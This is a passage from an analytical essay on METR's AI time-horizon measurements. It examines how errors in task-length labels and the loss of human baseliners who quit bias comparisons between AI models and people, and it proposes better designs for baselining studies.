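Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks are not producing the long horizons. However, the check can't detect overestimates that stay under the limit. And once no task is longer than eight hours, a ten-hour horizon lies outside the data and depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

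Noise and failed attempts are separate problems, and a full analysis would correct for both. Multiplying the two corrections gives only a rough estimate, because the noise is mainly in the estimated task lengths, while the lost attempts mainly affect the measured ones. Starting from 12 hours, a 36% cut for noise followed by a 28% to 47% increase for failed attempts gives a horizon of about 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published figure.

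The two corrections don't cancel out for older models. Noise made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, which was released in late 2025, so correcting for it lowers only the newest points on METR's chart and makes recent growth look slower. But noise makes 80% horizons too short, and METR suggests raising them by perhaps 20%. Counting failed attempts would raise them further.

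### People who know the code

All of these corrections are small compared with the gap between baseliners and people who already know a project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that held for every task, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time.

This is a choice of comparison more than an error in the data. AI models did worse on those issues than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would, which makes sense because an AI model also starts without knowing the project. Contractors' times are therefore better for predicting which tasks a model can do. The maintainer's time may matter more to someone deciding whether to give a model a job that an experienced colleague could do. Kwa and colleagues tested only a small set of issues from one organisation,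 so the ratio could be quite different elsewhere.

Timing newcomers instead of maintainers can also change the doubling time, because newcomers lose proportionally more time on short tasks. For example, a newcomer might need an hour to learn how a project works and then work as fast as a maintainer. A fix that takes the maintainer five minutes would take the newcomer 65 minutes, and a four-hour job would take five hours. The two jobs are 5.6 doublings apart in the maintainer's time but only 2.2 apart in the newcomer's. If AI models progressed from the first job to the second, their time horizon would seem to double much faster on the maintainer's scale.

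Kwa and colleagues may have seen this effect in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects such as Django. Its time ratings are meant to reflect how long someone familiar with the code would need. On those ratings, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest the ratings may understate contractors' times more on easy issues than on hard ones. Attrition could similarly change the measured doubling time if slow newcomers gave up on long tasks, making the time labels for those tasks too short.

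### The trend and the acceleration

METR is more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction because the models attempt the same tasks. If the collection includes unusually easy four-hour tasks, the horizon of every model that can attempt them appears longer, and the slope changes less than the individual points. They estimated that horizons double every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

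METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He thought the more important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the forecast that horizons would reach a month of work in about 2030.

Errors in the level of time horizons have only a modest effect on such a forecast. If horizons double every seven months and are really 47% longer than published, AI models will reach any given horizon about four months earlier than forecast. Even a tenfold error would move the date by less than two years.

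Kwa also argued that the doubling time would change little even if the error grew with task length, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. That range is about 13 doublings. If the labels were right for the shortest tasks and the error grew steadily to a factor of two for the longest, it would add or remove one doubling in 13, changing the doubling time by about 8%. This agrees well with ErnestScribbler's result.

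Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that the argument is weaker for recent progress. Most of the longer tasks have no successful baseline attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. Only the strongest models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks, and a few points at the end of the chart determine whether the trend appears to change.

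The recent pace of growth is sensitive to errors in the long labels. Cotra gives a horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. That is 1.3 doublings, or one every two months. If label errors affected only Opus 4.6, a true horizon of six hours would make the doubling time more than nine months, and a true horizon of 24 hours would make it about five weeks. Two models are too few to establish a pace, but the longer trend since GPT-2 changes by only about 7% if the last horizon is halved.

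If timing only successful attempts makes tasks of four to eight hours look too short, models that can do those tasks are better than they appear, and METR has understated the acceleration. METR has overstated it if researchers overestimate how long the tasks that nobody finished would take. The labels change from baseliners' times to researchers' estimates at around eight hours, so mixing the two could produce an apparent acceleration as models move from one kind to the other, as in the table of average labels above.

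Even if every human time were exact, the data might not show which kind of growth will continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they matched it about equally well. The models gave similar estimates of past progress but very different forecasts.

### How difficulty rises on long tasks

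Nguyen and Fithian inferred tasks' difficulty for AI models from the models' passes and fails, and found that its relation to human time is nearly straight above 30 minutes. This offers an indirect check on the labels of long tasks. If the cap on baseliners had made those labels too close together, a small increase in the label would hide a large increase in real work, and difficulty should rise unusually fast between two hours and about six, which it does not. Difficulty also doesn't level off at the top, as it should if researchers had greatly overestimated the longest tasks.

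This is mildly reassuring, but it can't rule out either error. The check depends on AI difficulty rising steadily with the true human time, which nobody has measured for the longest tasks. The two errors could also hide each other where measured and estimated labels overlap. Nguyen and Fithian were studying a different question, so they assumed that METR had measured the human times well.

They also gave each AI model an ability score based on its results across all the tasks. After they rescaled the scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the scores and horizons agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The pattern of progress from one model to the next therefore seems to come mostly from which tasks the models pass, while the human times mainly convert it into hours. But they set the number of doublings of human time per point of ability to fit METR's horizons. If lost attempts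 had compressed the whole scale of human times, the doubling time would have been wrong even though the scores still matched.

Nguyen and Fithian found that AI difficulty levels off across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. This hardly matters for the strongest models, whose fitted curves are almost the same with or without the flat stretch, but it shows that the relationship between human time and AI difficulty can change along the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the straight line should continue beyond 30 hours, the current maximum. Difficulty might level off again, so that a model's horizon could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement, or it might rise more steeply. A fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal either change, and errors in the human times for such long tasks could look just like a change in difficulty.

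## What is the time horizon of the humans themselves?

Kwa and colleagues estimate the baseliners' time horizon at about an hour and a half, although METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours on a task. They used the same method as for AI models, scoring every baseline attempt as a pass or a fail and fitting a logistic curve that relates the chance of a pass to the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%.

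The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives the details of the curve. It crosses 50% at 98 minutes, and its slope, β, is about 0.39 per doubling of task length. Those two numbers imply the following success rates:

| Task length | Baseliners who succeed, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% |
| 8 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 66% |
| 98 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
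| 16 hours | 22% |

A third of the attempts at half-hour tasks in the table fail, and the eight-hour time cap can't be the reason. If people's times vary as much as METR estimates (σ = 0.78), fewer than one person in a thousand would need more than eight hours for a half-hour task. So most of the people who failed must have left early, guessed, made a mistake or lacked the expertise.

### Why not eight hours?

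Kwa and colleagues had expected a horizon of around eight hours, reasoning that a person given x hours should have a time horizon of x hours. They call the measured figure artificially low because many failures seemed to result from a payment scheme that made it worthwhile to abandon hard tasks. They also warn that the human horizon isn't directly comparable with those of AI models. They write that, taken at face value, it would mean the best models would overtake people in under seven months. The same paper estimates o3's horizon at about 110 minutes, which is already longer than the measured human horizon.

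Because of how METR labels its tasks, the human horizon would be well below the expected eight hours even if nobody gave up. A task that half of the people finished within the eight-hour cap would have a label of about 4.3 hours, and that would be the human horizon. Early exits, wrong answers and missing expertise have to explain only the drop from 4.3 hours to 1.5.

The length labels also make it hard to measure cleanly how people do on long tasks. A task has a measured length only if somebody solved it, so a measured task with four attempts has a human success rate of at least 25%. If everybody failed, the task has an estimated length and a success rate of zero. Including the estimated tasks adds a string of zeros at the long end of the human curve, while excluding them leaves out the tasks on which people did worst.

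### Whose failures count

Suppose four baseliners attempt a task and only one solves it, in four hours. The task's length is then four hours, which ignores the three failed attempts. An AI model that passes 40% of its runs has done better than the baseliners, who passed 25%, but its result still counts as evidence that its time horizon is under four hours.

Across the whole collection, a model that succeeded exactly as often as the baseliners at every task length would receive a time horizon of about 98 minutes. Many readers would take this to mean the model could do an hour and a half of work while a person could do a full day's.

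AI models also abandon tasks, and those runs count against them. Kwa and colleagues judged that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of the 32 failed runs they examined. For a version of GPT-4, the figure was 8 of 31.

This is the critics' case that METR holds models to a stricter standard than people. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the human curve implies a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks, so it isn't clear why an AI model should need 50% to count as human-level. (The 3% is for a calendar month. METR's working month of 167 hours gives about 7%, which hardly weakens the argument.)

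METR argues in its defence that a task length is supposed to describe the task, and that the amount of work in a task stays the same when a bored or unqualified person fails it. Quitting by a model also differs from quitting by a person, because a model that tends to give up will probably do so for its users too, whereas a contractor who left for a better bonus might have finished under an ordinary employment contract.

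METR also removes some irrelevant failures on the AI side. It describes adjusting the software around a model to deal with spurious failures, restarting runs when the infrastructure breaks, and checking that the model had a large enough budget of tokens (the units of text that it reads and writes). These steps target particular causes, whereas the rule for task lengths drops every human failure, whatever the cause.

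I think METR's defence justifies its task lengths but not comparisons with people. A task's length can reasonably mean how long a competent person takes, leaving out those who weren't competent or weren't trying. But the 50% in an AI model's time horizon is then unrelated to how often people succeed, so it doesn't represent the human level. Better task lengths wouldn't change this. Counting failed attempts, as ErnestScribbler did, raises AI horizons, but a model must still pass half its runs, however often people pass.

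RE-Bench is an exception because its pass mark is the average score of the people who did not drop out. A model that passes half the time performs about as well as they did, although they were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the mark.

### Where the curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed 50% with the human success rate at each task length. It draws the human curve and an AI model's curve on the same graph and finds the length at which they cross. If the model is better on short tasks, the crossing is the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as the baseliners. In the notation used for time horizons, the crossing point t* is given by:

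log t* = (β_AI log h_AI − β_human log h_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a β of 0.58, while the human baseliners have 98 minutes and 0.39. With these values, the formula puts the crossover at about 4.5 hours (the post's unrounded figure is 269 minutes), where both succeed about 36% of the time. GPT-5 does better on shorter tasks, and people do better on longer ones because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

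Crossing points measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for ordinary 50% horizons over the same period. Most of this difference is a consequence of the formula rather than a discovery about AI progress. With slopes like those of GPT-5 and the baseliners, β_AI/(β_AI − β_human) is about 3, so the crossing point grows as the cube of the model's horizon. A horizon that doubles every 6.8 months would make the crossing point double about every 2.3 months even if nothing else changed.

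The post also argues that the crossing point will become infinite at a finite date, when the AI curve falls as gently as the human one. It projected this for around mid-2026, or somewhat later against stronger human results. The statistical support for this pattern of growth depended on which models the fit included, and the post recommends caution about it.

Then METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's β was 0.40, almost the same as the human value, and its curve crossed the human curve at 444 billion minutes, or roughly 840,000 years. The curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model METR had measured a month earlier, crossed the human curve at 440 minutes.

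The post interprets the 444 billion figure as a sign that Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's baseliners, on average, at every task length in the collection, and doesn't treat it as a literal estimate. It also recalculates the crossing points on the assumption that better-paid people would do better on the longest tasks, succeeding on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, with their results on one-minute tasks unchanged. The crossing point then falls to 35.9 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max slightly ahead, although the crossing point for Opus 4.5 had been a billion times longer.

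### Why a few lost attempts matter so much

Two nearly parallel lines cross far away, and a small change in the slope of either can move the crossing point a long way. Attrition changes the slope of the human line because people abandon long tasks more often than short ones.

Suppose the human success rate at 16 hours came from nine attempts, two of them successful (about 22%). A researcher then reviews the seven failures and excludes those that seem unrelated to the task. The table uses the post's method to calculate the crossing point for Opus 4.5 after each decision.

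| Failures excluded | Human success at 16 hours | Crossing point for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 444 billion minutes |
| One | 25% | about 3 years |
| Two | 29% | about 10 days |
| Three | 33% | about 15 hours |
| Five | 50% | 36 minutes |

The first two rows differ only because of one broken internet connection. METR believes that a substantial fraction of human failures were irrelevant but can't say exactly which, so all five rows are consistent with what is known about the baseliners.

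The AI line is uncertain too. If Opus 4.5 kept its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but had GPT-5's slope, the crossing point would be about 41 hours. Some of Opus 4.5's gentle slope may come from random error in the task lengths, and Nguyen and Fithian usually got better predictions by giving all AI models the same slope. The post's calculation also used fits from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that restrains the fitted parameters and so can affect the slopes.

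It is safer to compare success rates at a length that people have attempted. On the fitted curves, Opus 4.5 completes about 43% of eight-hour tasks and the baseliners about 29%. Excluding about 45% of the human failures would close this gap. That is a large share, but not absurd given the incentives, so even the claim that Opus 4.5 overtook the baseliners on eight-hour tasks is less secure than the two curves suggest.

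### Three different things to compare an AI model with

Much of the disagreement comes from using "human performance" for three different quantities. In an invented example, ten qualified people start a task. Four solve it, with a geometric mean time of three hours. Three leave for other work, two submit wrong answers and one runs out of time. With good pay for finishing and unlimited time, eight of the ten would have succeeded. An AI model passes 60% of its runs on the same task.

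| Human reference | Value | Question it answers | How the AI model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of those who finish | 3 hours | How much skilled work does a correct solution take? | It usually completes this three-hour task |
| Success rate of those who start | 40% | How often would someone hired on these terms deliver? | Better than people |
| Success rate of motivated experts with enough time | 80% | How reliably can the right people do this? | Worse than people |

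All three statements about the AI model are true. METR's time horizons for AI are based on how long the task took the human baseliners who finished it. The human horizon of 1.5 hours and the original crossing points are based on the success rate of all the baseliners who started.

A company choosing between a model and a freelancer should care about the success rate among everyone who starts a task, if it would hire similar people on similar terms. Giving up is then part of what the company would be buying, and excluding it would overstate the freelancer's success rate. A test of whether AI has reached human ability should compare it with motivated experts. Kwa and colleagues checked that at least one person could do each task, which shows only that the experts' success rate is above zero. The 50% in the post's sensitivity test is an assumption about what better incentives would achieve.

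Results for experts could be very different from those for baseliners. On one of the real code issues that METR gave to both groups, a maintainer produced a ready-to-use fix in 20 minutes. A baseliner spent 113 minutes on the same issue, and the fix scored only 0.25 out of 1 because it still needed changes. This partial failure is evidence of how newcomers perform, but it is almost no evidence of what the maintainers could do.

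An employer can also pick the right person for each task. If different engineers succeed at different tasks, a group who each solve half the tasks could together solve far more than half. Running the same AI model again helps less. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

With unlimited time, experts' success rate might not fall to 50% at any task length, in which case the human time horizon would have no finite value. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical forum post, questions whether the concept describes people at all, asking in what sense the productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt could be attributed to the "time horizon" of their minds. This objection has some force against treating 1.5 hours as a property of human beings, but less against using the figure to describe how a particular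 group did on particular tasks under an eight-hour cap.

### METR's comparison in November 2026

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also compares AI models with people. According to Newsroom America, it rates task difficulty by how long human testers took to finish, so its time horizons still use the times of those who finish. It compares performance directly on one task that requires judgment, scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

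How much attrition can distort a direct comparison between a model and people depends on how the abandoned attempts are counted. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of tasks, while people solve 50%, fail 30% and abandon 20%. If the abandoned attempts count as failures, the model is ahead by ten points. If they are left out, people solve 62.5% of the rest and are slightly ahead. Had everyone stayed, the human rate could have been anywhere from 50% to 70%. When abandoned attempts count as failures, attrition could account for a model's entire lead unless that lead is larger than the share of attempts that people abandoned.

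Optimization tasks lose less information when someone quits early, since a person who leaves after two hours has usually improved the program somewhat. But using their two-hour score in place of the one they would have reached in eight hours would make people look weaker than they are. Excluding them could make the human group look stronger than it is, if people who are doing badly are the most likely to leave.

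The same reasoning applies when people win, as they did at scoring philosophical arguments. If unfinished human attempts counted as failures in that comparison, people won despite attrition. If it included only people who finished, selection could explain some of their lead.

Even with no attrition, a model that matched METR's baseliners would not necessarily match the best engineers. In a January note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than its baseliners. A model on par with the baseliners could therefore still be behind experts who have strong reasons to finish, particularly on long tasks, where attrition is likely to be highest.

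## How can a study keep people on long tasks, or learn from those who leave?

METR's bonuses for finishing a task already grew in proportion to its length, but many baseliners still left long tasks. A proportional bonus has a lower expected value per hour on a long task because fewer people earn it. Organisers could correct for this by dividing the bonus by the success rate. At $50 per hour of task length, an eight-hour task with a 40% success rate would carry a bonus of $1,000, and a one-hour task with a 90% success rate would carry about $56. Someone with an average chance of success could then expect $50 per hour of task length from either task.

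This requires the organisers to know the length and the success rate before they have measured them. If they calculate the bonus from the times of successful attempts, the selection bias also lowers the pay. Under METR's formula, a task that actually takes eight hours but has a recorded length of 4.3 hours would pay $215 instead of $400, which gives slow people even less reason to stay. It's safer to set the bonus from a rough estimate and not revise it.

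### Paying people to stay without paying them to be slow

Hourly pay weakens the incentive to work fast. At $100 an hour, a baseliner who finishes an hour sooner loses $100 unless she has other work to go to. METR's speed bonus counteracts this, but it also gives slower people a reason to quit. A compromise would be to pay for the full eight hours if someone solves the task, however early. Someone who finished after five hours would get $800, and someone who quit after three would get $300. But a person who expects to need all eight hours gains nothing extra from finishing. Any reward for speed has this problem, because it is worth least to the slowest people, whom the study most needs to keep.

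Slow working probably causes a smaller error than attrition. If hourly pay made everyone take 15% longer, an eight-hour task would have a recorded length of 9.2 hours. If the slower half left instead, the recorded length would be 4.3 hours. Organisers can also check the screen recordings for slow working, but they have no recording of the hours a leaver never worked.

Paying for partial progress helps people who doubt they will finish. The baseliner in the earlier example, three hours into a task with a $400 bonus, expected only $24 an hour from staying. Suppose the organisers split the bonus into four $100 payments, and she thinks she has an 80% chance of reaching the next checkpoint within two hours. She now expects $40 an hour, though switching to the short task would still pay $80. Once she has passed three checkpoints, only $100 remains for what may be the hardest part, so equal payments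 can make people more likely to quit near the end. Later checkpoints should therefore pay more.

Paying people for partial work also requires a way to score it. HCAST scores run from 0 to 1, but many of its tasks allow only 0 or 1. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on issues from METR's own code, maintainers graded the fixes by hand. A fix scored 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 if they could accept it despite small flaws, and 1 if it was ready to use. Maintainers could grade abandoned code in the same way, but that would take their time. Checkpoints that people know about in advance show them how to break up the problem, which makes the task easier than the one the AI models get.

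### Deciding who does which task

If organisers assign tasks at random among qualified people, strong engineers can't choose or avoid the hard ones. Contracting people for a whole day's work on one task would also mean they couldn't earn more by quitting.

But assignment doesn't force anyone to finish, as METR found in its developer study. People who dislike the terms may also refuse to join. METR saw this risk when it considered having each developer work either always or never with AI. Developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might stay out of the study, and the results would be less precise.

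METR's other proposals for that study included fixed tasks, higher pay, and shorter, more intense experiments. A baselining study can use the first two, but it can't shorten the tasks, because it measures how long they take.

Screening for expertise before the attempt makes failures easier to interpret. A baseliner might write a small graphics-processor program before the organisers give her the eight-hour version. If she passes and later fails the long task, they can't dismiss her as unqualified just because she failed. Her time on the small program also gives them a measure of her speed, even if she leaves the long task after an hour. But strict screening shrinks an already small pool of people and can produce times that describe only the fastest specialists.

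### Raising the time cap

Raising the time cap increases the cost per attempt but can reduce the cost per success. The table applies the log-normal formula to a task with a true median of eight hours, using METR's estimate of 0.78 for σ and assuming that everyone works until they finish or reach the cap.

| Time cap | Share who finish | Recorded length | Paid hours per attempt | Paid hours per success |
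|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| 16 hours | 81% | 6.2 hours | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| 24 hours | 92% | 7.1 hours | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 hours | 96% | 7.5 hours | 10.3 | 10.7 |

With an eight-hour cap, half of the people work the full eight hours without finishing, so they produce no completion time. Doubling the cap lets most of them finish, which reduces the paid hours per success. Raising the cap saves much more on longer tasks. If the true median is 32 hours, an eight-hour cap requires about 210 paid hours per success, while a 64-hour cap requires about 44.

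Raising the cap too far wastes paid hours on people who will never finish. If a fifth of the baseliners could never solve the eight-hour task, each success would take 16.7 paid hours with an eight-hour cap, 15.8 with a 16-hour cap and 19 with a 32-hour cap. If the organisers can guess the median time, a cap of about twice that therefore seems a reasonable starting point.

Time caps above eight hours also spread an attempt over several days. People can then think about the problem overnight without that time being counted, and they have more chances to drop out.

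### Scoring what people achieve in a fixed time

A fixed-time study gives everyone the same number of hours and measures how good their work is at the end. RE-Bench uses this design, and its baseliners came from the same pool as HCAST's and had similar incentives.

The score depends on the task. For one task, it is the logarithm of the time a script takes to fine-tune a model on 1,000 examples, so cutting the time from ten minutes to five counts as much as cutting it from four to two. For another, the baseliner builds software that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems, and the score is the percentage of 175 problems solved.

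Someone who quits early may still leave a partly improved program that can be scored. If the study counts each person's best version so far, that score is a lower bound on what they would have achieved by staying.

Kwa and colleagues still based the pass marks only on people who worked for seven to nine hours. They would hardly have needed that rule if everyone had worked the full eight hours, so some people probably stopped early.

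The design doesn't measure a completion time, because a program can nearly always be made faster. METR chose the eight-hour label. With a four-hour limit, the same tasks would have been four-hour tasks with lower pass marks. Organisers could therefore get several task lengths from each session by saving everyone's score as they work. The typical score after two hours could be the pass mark for a two-hour task, the typical score after four hours the pass mark for a four-hour task, and so on, without anyone having to finish. But the method works only where progress is gradual and measurable, and it can't produce a label longer than the session.

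METR's pilot of 30 November 2026 compared scores over time in a similar way, using a task that closely resembles one of RE-Bench's. METR reports that people using Fable 5 progressed about 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. The pilot counted only active human time. Developers in the earlier study had trouble reporting their hours because they often did unrelated work while an AI agent ran.

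### When random assignment isn't enough

METR randomly assigned the AI models in its pilot, but this makes groups comparable only at the start. If people struggling with the weaker model were more likely to leave, the results from those who remained would make that model look better than it was, and the measured speed-up would be too small.

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, showed how badly dropout can mislead. In one online experiment, some participants had to justify their views on gun control in writing and others didn't. According to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of the people asked to write dropped out, while nobody in the other group did. Most of those who left opposed gun control, so writing about it seemed to make people favour it.

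Suppose 100 people start in the writing group, half of them in favour of gun control, and 36 leave, 30 of them opponents. Of the 64 who remain, 44 are in favour, so support has risen from 50% to 69% although nobody has changed their mind.

The participants who quit gave up their payment. Paying only on completion therefore doesn't guarantee that people will finish, at least in short online studies with small payments.

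In a separate experiment, Zhou and Fishbach halved the dropout rate with two instructions, one of which told people how important it was not to quit midway. Professionals deciding whether to spend another five hours on a graphics-processor program may respond less, but the instructions are easy to try. If the instructions reduced the share who leave an eight-hour task from a half to a quarter, the recorded length would rise from 4.3 hours to 5.7, even if everyone who still left was slower than everyone who stayed.

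### Asking people why they are leaving

The easiest way to learn from people who leave is to record when they stop and ask them why. They could choose from a short list of reasons, such as a better-paid task, an interruption, missing knowledge or too much work left. Some will choose a reason that makes them look good, but the organisers can compare it with the screen recording. METR often had to guess at people's motives, so even rough answers would help.

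Organisers should also ask everyone, every hour or so, how much longer they expect to need. They can then use the finishers' actual times to check how accurate such guesses are and correct the leavers' guesses. If finishers typically took 1.5 times as long as they had guessed for the remaining work, a leaver who has worked for three hours and expects to need six more would get a corrected total of 12 hours.

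That correction may be too large. If two people need the same time, the one who overestimates it is more likely to leave, so leavers' guesses may be higher than stayers'. The questions could also affect the attempt by prompting a baseliner to notice how much work is left.

In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein mentioned survival analysis as a way to use failed attempts, but he thought METR would need more people on each task to do it effectively. Better information about each exit can make up for some of that shortage. Researchers may learn more about a task from five people who quit with a roughly known amount of work left than from 20 whose progress is unknown.

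### Paying some leavers to continue

A study can estimate how long leavers would have needed by paying a random sample of them to continue. Survey organisations do something similar with people who don't reply. They make a special effort to reach a random sample of them, then weight each person reached to represent several who weren't.

Suppose 20 people start a task with a true median of eight hours and no time cap. The faster ten finish, with a geometric mean of 4.3 hours. The other ten see that they would need more than eight hours and leave after three hours. The organisers pick five of the leavers at random and offer them generous terms to continue. All five finish, with a geometric mean of 14.9 hours in total. Each of them counts twice because half the leavers were picked, so the combined geometric mean is √(4.3 × 14.9), or 8.0 hours. A survival model would put the median far too low,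 as in the earlier examples where people foresee a long job.

The five would need about 70 more hours in total, nearly as many as all 20 had worked until then. At $100 an hour, the extra time would cost $7,000 for one task, before any bonuses.

Some leavers will refuse even a generous offer. If two of the five did, they would represent four of the original 20 people, so the share with unknown times would still fall from 50% to 20%. The organisers would have to make the offer as soon as someone quits, before she forgets how her program works. They would also have to keep baseliners from expecting it, since the prospect of better pay would give them another reason to quit.

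### Randomising the bonus

Random bonuses provide the variation that the selection models described earlier need. Before each attempt starts, the organisers randomly assign a completion bonus of, say, $400 or $1,000. The bonus shouldn't depend on speed.

The earlier example needed about 140 successes in each group. If half of the people finish with the small bonus and 80% finish with the large one, the study needs 280 attempts with the small bonus and 175 with the large one. The total of 455 is almost the same as the number of HCAST attempts in METR's 2025 study. The bonuses alone would cost $196,000.

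A smaller experiment that varies the bonus could still be useful. If people offered the larger bonus finish more often and their successful attempts take longer, slower people were probably quitting when the bonus was smaller. The organisers would also have to check that the larger bonus hadn't attracted slower people to start. Contractors may also compare offers, and someone who learns that a colleague was offered $1,000 may give up sooner on a task worth $400.

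### What evaluators should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes requirements for human baselines. Evaluators should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions, including the resources people could use, and any differences from the AI models' test. If they summarise the human results with something other than the mean or the measure they use for the model, they should briefly justify it.

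METR's time horizons would need that justification, because they use the geometric mean of successful times for people and pass rates for AI models. Kwa and colleagues give one. Under the standard, evaluators who have no human baseline should also explain why and offer another reference point. If that reference point comes from expert judgment, they should describe how they obtained it. METR would therefore need to explain how it estimated the length of each long task in its collection that nobody had finished.

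Those items would not be enough to judge attrition. For that, a reader also needs to know, for each task:

- how many people were offered it, declined it and started it
- how many succeeded, submitted a wrong answer, left or reached the cap, and after how long
- which attempts came from the same person, using anonymous labels
- the pay, the cap and the other work available at the time
- how many attempts the evaluators excluded, and under which rule

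With the second item alone, a reader could fit a survival model or calculate bounds. The last item would explain discrepancies such as the one between METR's totals of 558 and about 460 attempts. Most of this information is easy to record during a study but very hard to reconstruct afterwards. Publishing individual times might identify some baseliners to their colleagues, but evaluators could round the times and leave out personal details.

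### What baselining costs

METR had spent more than $150,000 on baselining by May 2025, not counting infrastructure or payments to task writers, according to Kwa's reply to abstractapplic. $150,000 is about $60 for each of the 2,529 hours in the 2025 study. It is also about $525 for each successful HCAST attempt, although some of the money paid for RE-Bench.

Few of METR's tasks heavily penalize a single mistake, partly because Kwa and colleagues wanted to limit the expected cost of human baselines. A study loses fewer attempts when people can recover from their mistakes, but mistakes in real work are often harder to recover from.

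Measuring even a few long tasks better could help a lot. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task might move Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours, the figure he remembered, to 8 or 20 hours.

### Tasks of a week or more

Lee suggests that METR would ideally add tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours. He calculates that a single 160-hour baseline would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

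The likely cost is much higher. Under the terms METR advertised in early 2025, each successful 160-hour baseline would cost $40,000 without any speed bonus, if half of the attempts failed after as much work as the successes. Four such baselines for one task would cost $160,000, about as much as METR had spent on all its baselining by May 2025.

Money would not solve the recruitment problem. Lee expects many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. That would leave people between jobs, or freelancers with few other clients, and nobody knows whether they are faster or slower than employed engineers. Each person could also do only a few long tasks a year, so organisers would have little chance to compare people's speeds across tasks.

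People are also more likely to drop out over a month for reasons unrelated to the task. If 3% of those remaining did so each working day, 97% would be left after one day but only 54% after 20. Following up with those who left could then mean paying each of them for weeks of extra work. A study that gave everyone a fixed time, such as eight hours, would avoid this, but on a month-long project it may measure little beyond how well someone starts.

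Baselining also takes time that evaluators may not have. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that AI models could master a new set of tasks before developers finish building it. A commenter on the post suggests running pilot studies on real work that needs doing anyway. Someone would already be paying for that work, and employees are less likely than contractors to abandon it. But Lee points out that goals in real workplaces change as people work, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a job was done well, and therefore about when it was finished.

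METR has also estimated human effort after the fact. It studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed. At that rate, the whole project would have taken about 5,600 hours, far more than anyone could time under baselining conditions, although the early gains were probably easier.

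METR calls the 16-hour figure very uncertain. The contributors said most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, and those hours are easy to forget. The method also has its own selection problem, because METR interviewed two people who had stayed with the project. Anyone who spent a month on it, improved nothing and left would be missing from the estimate.
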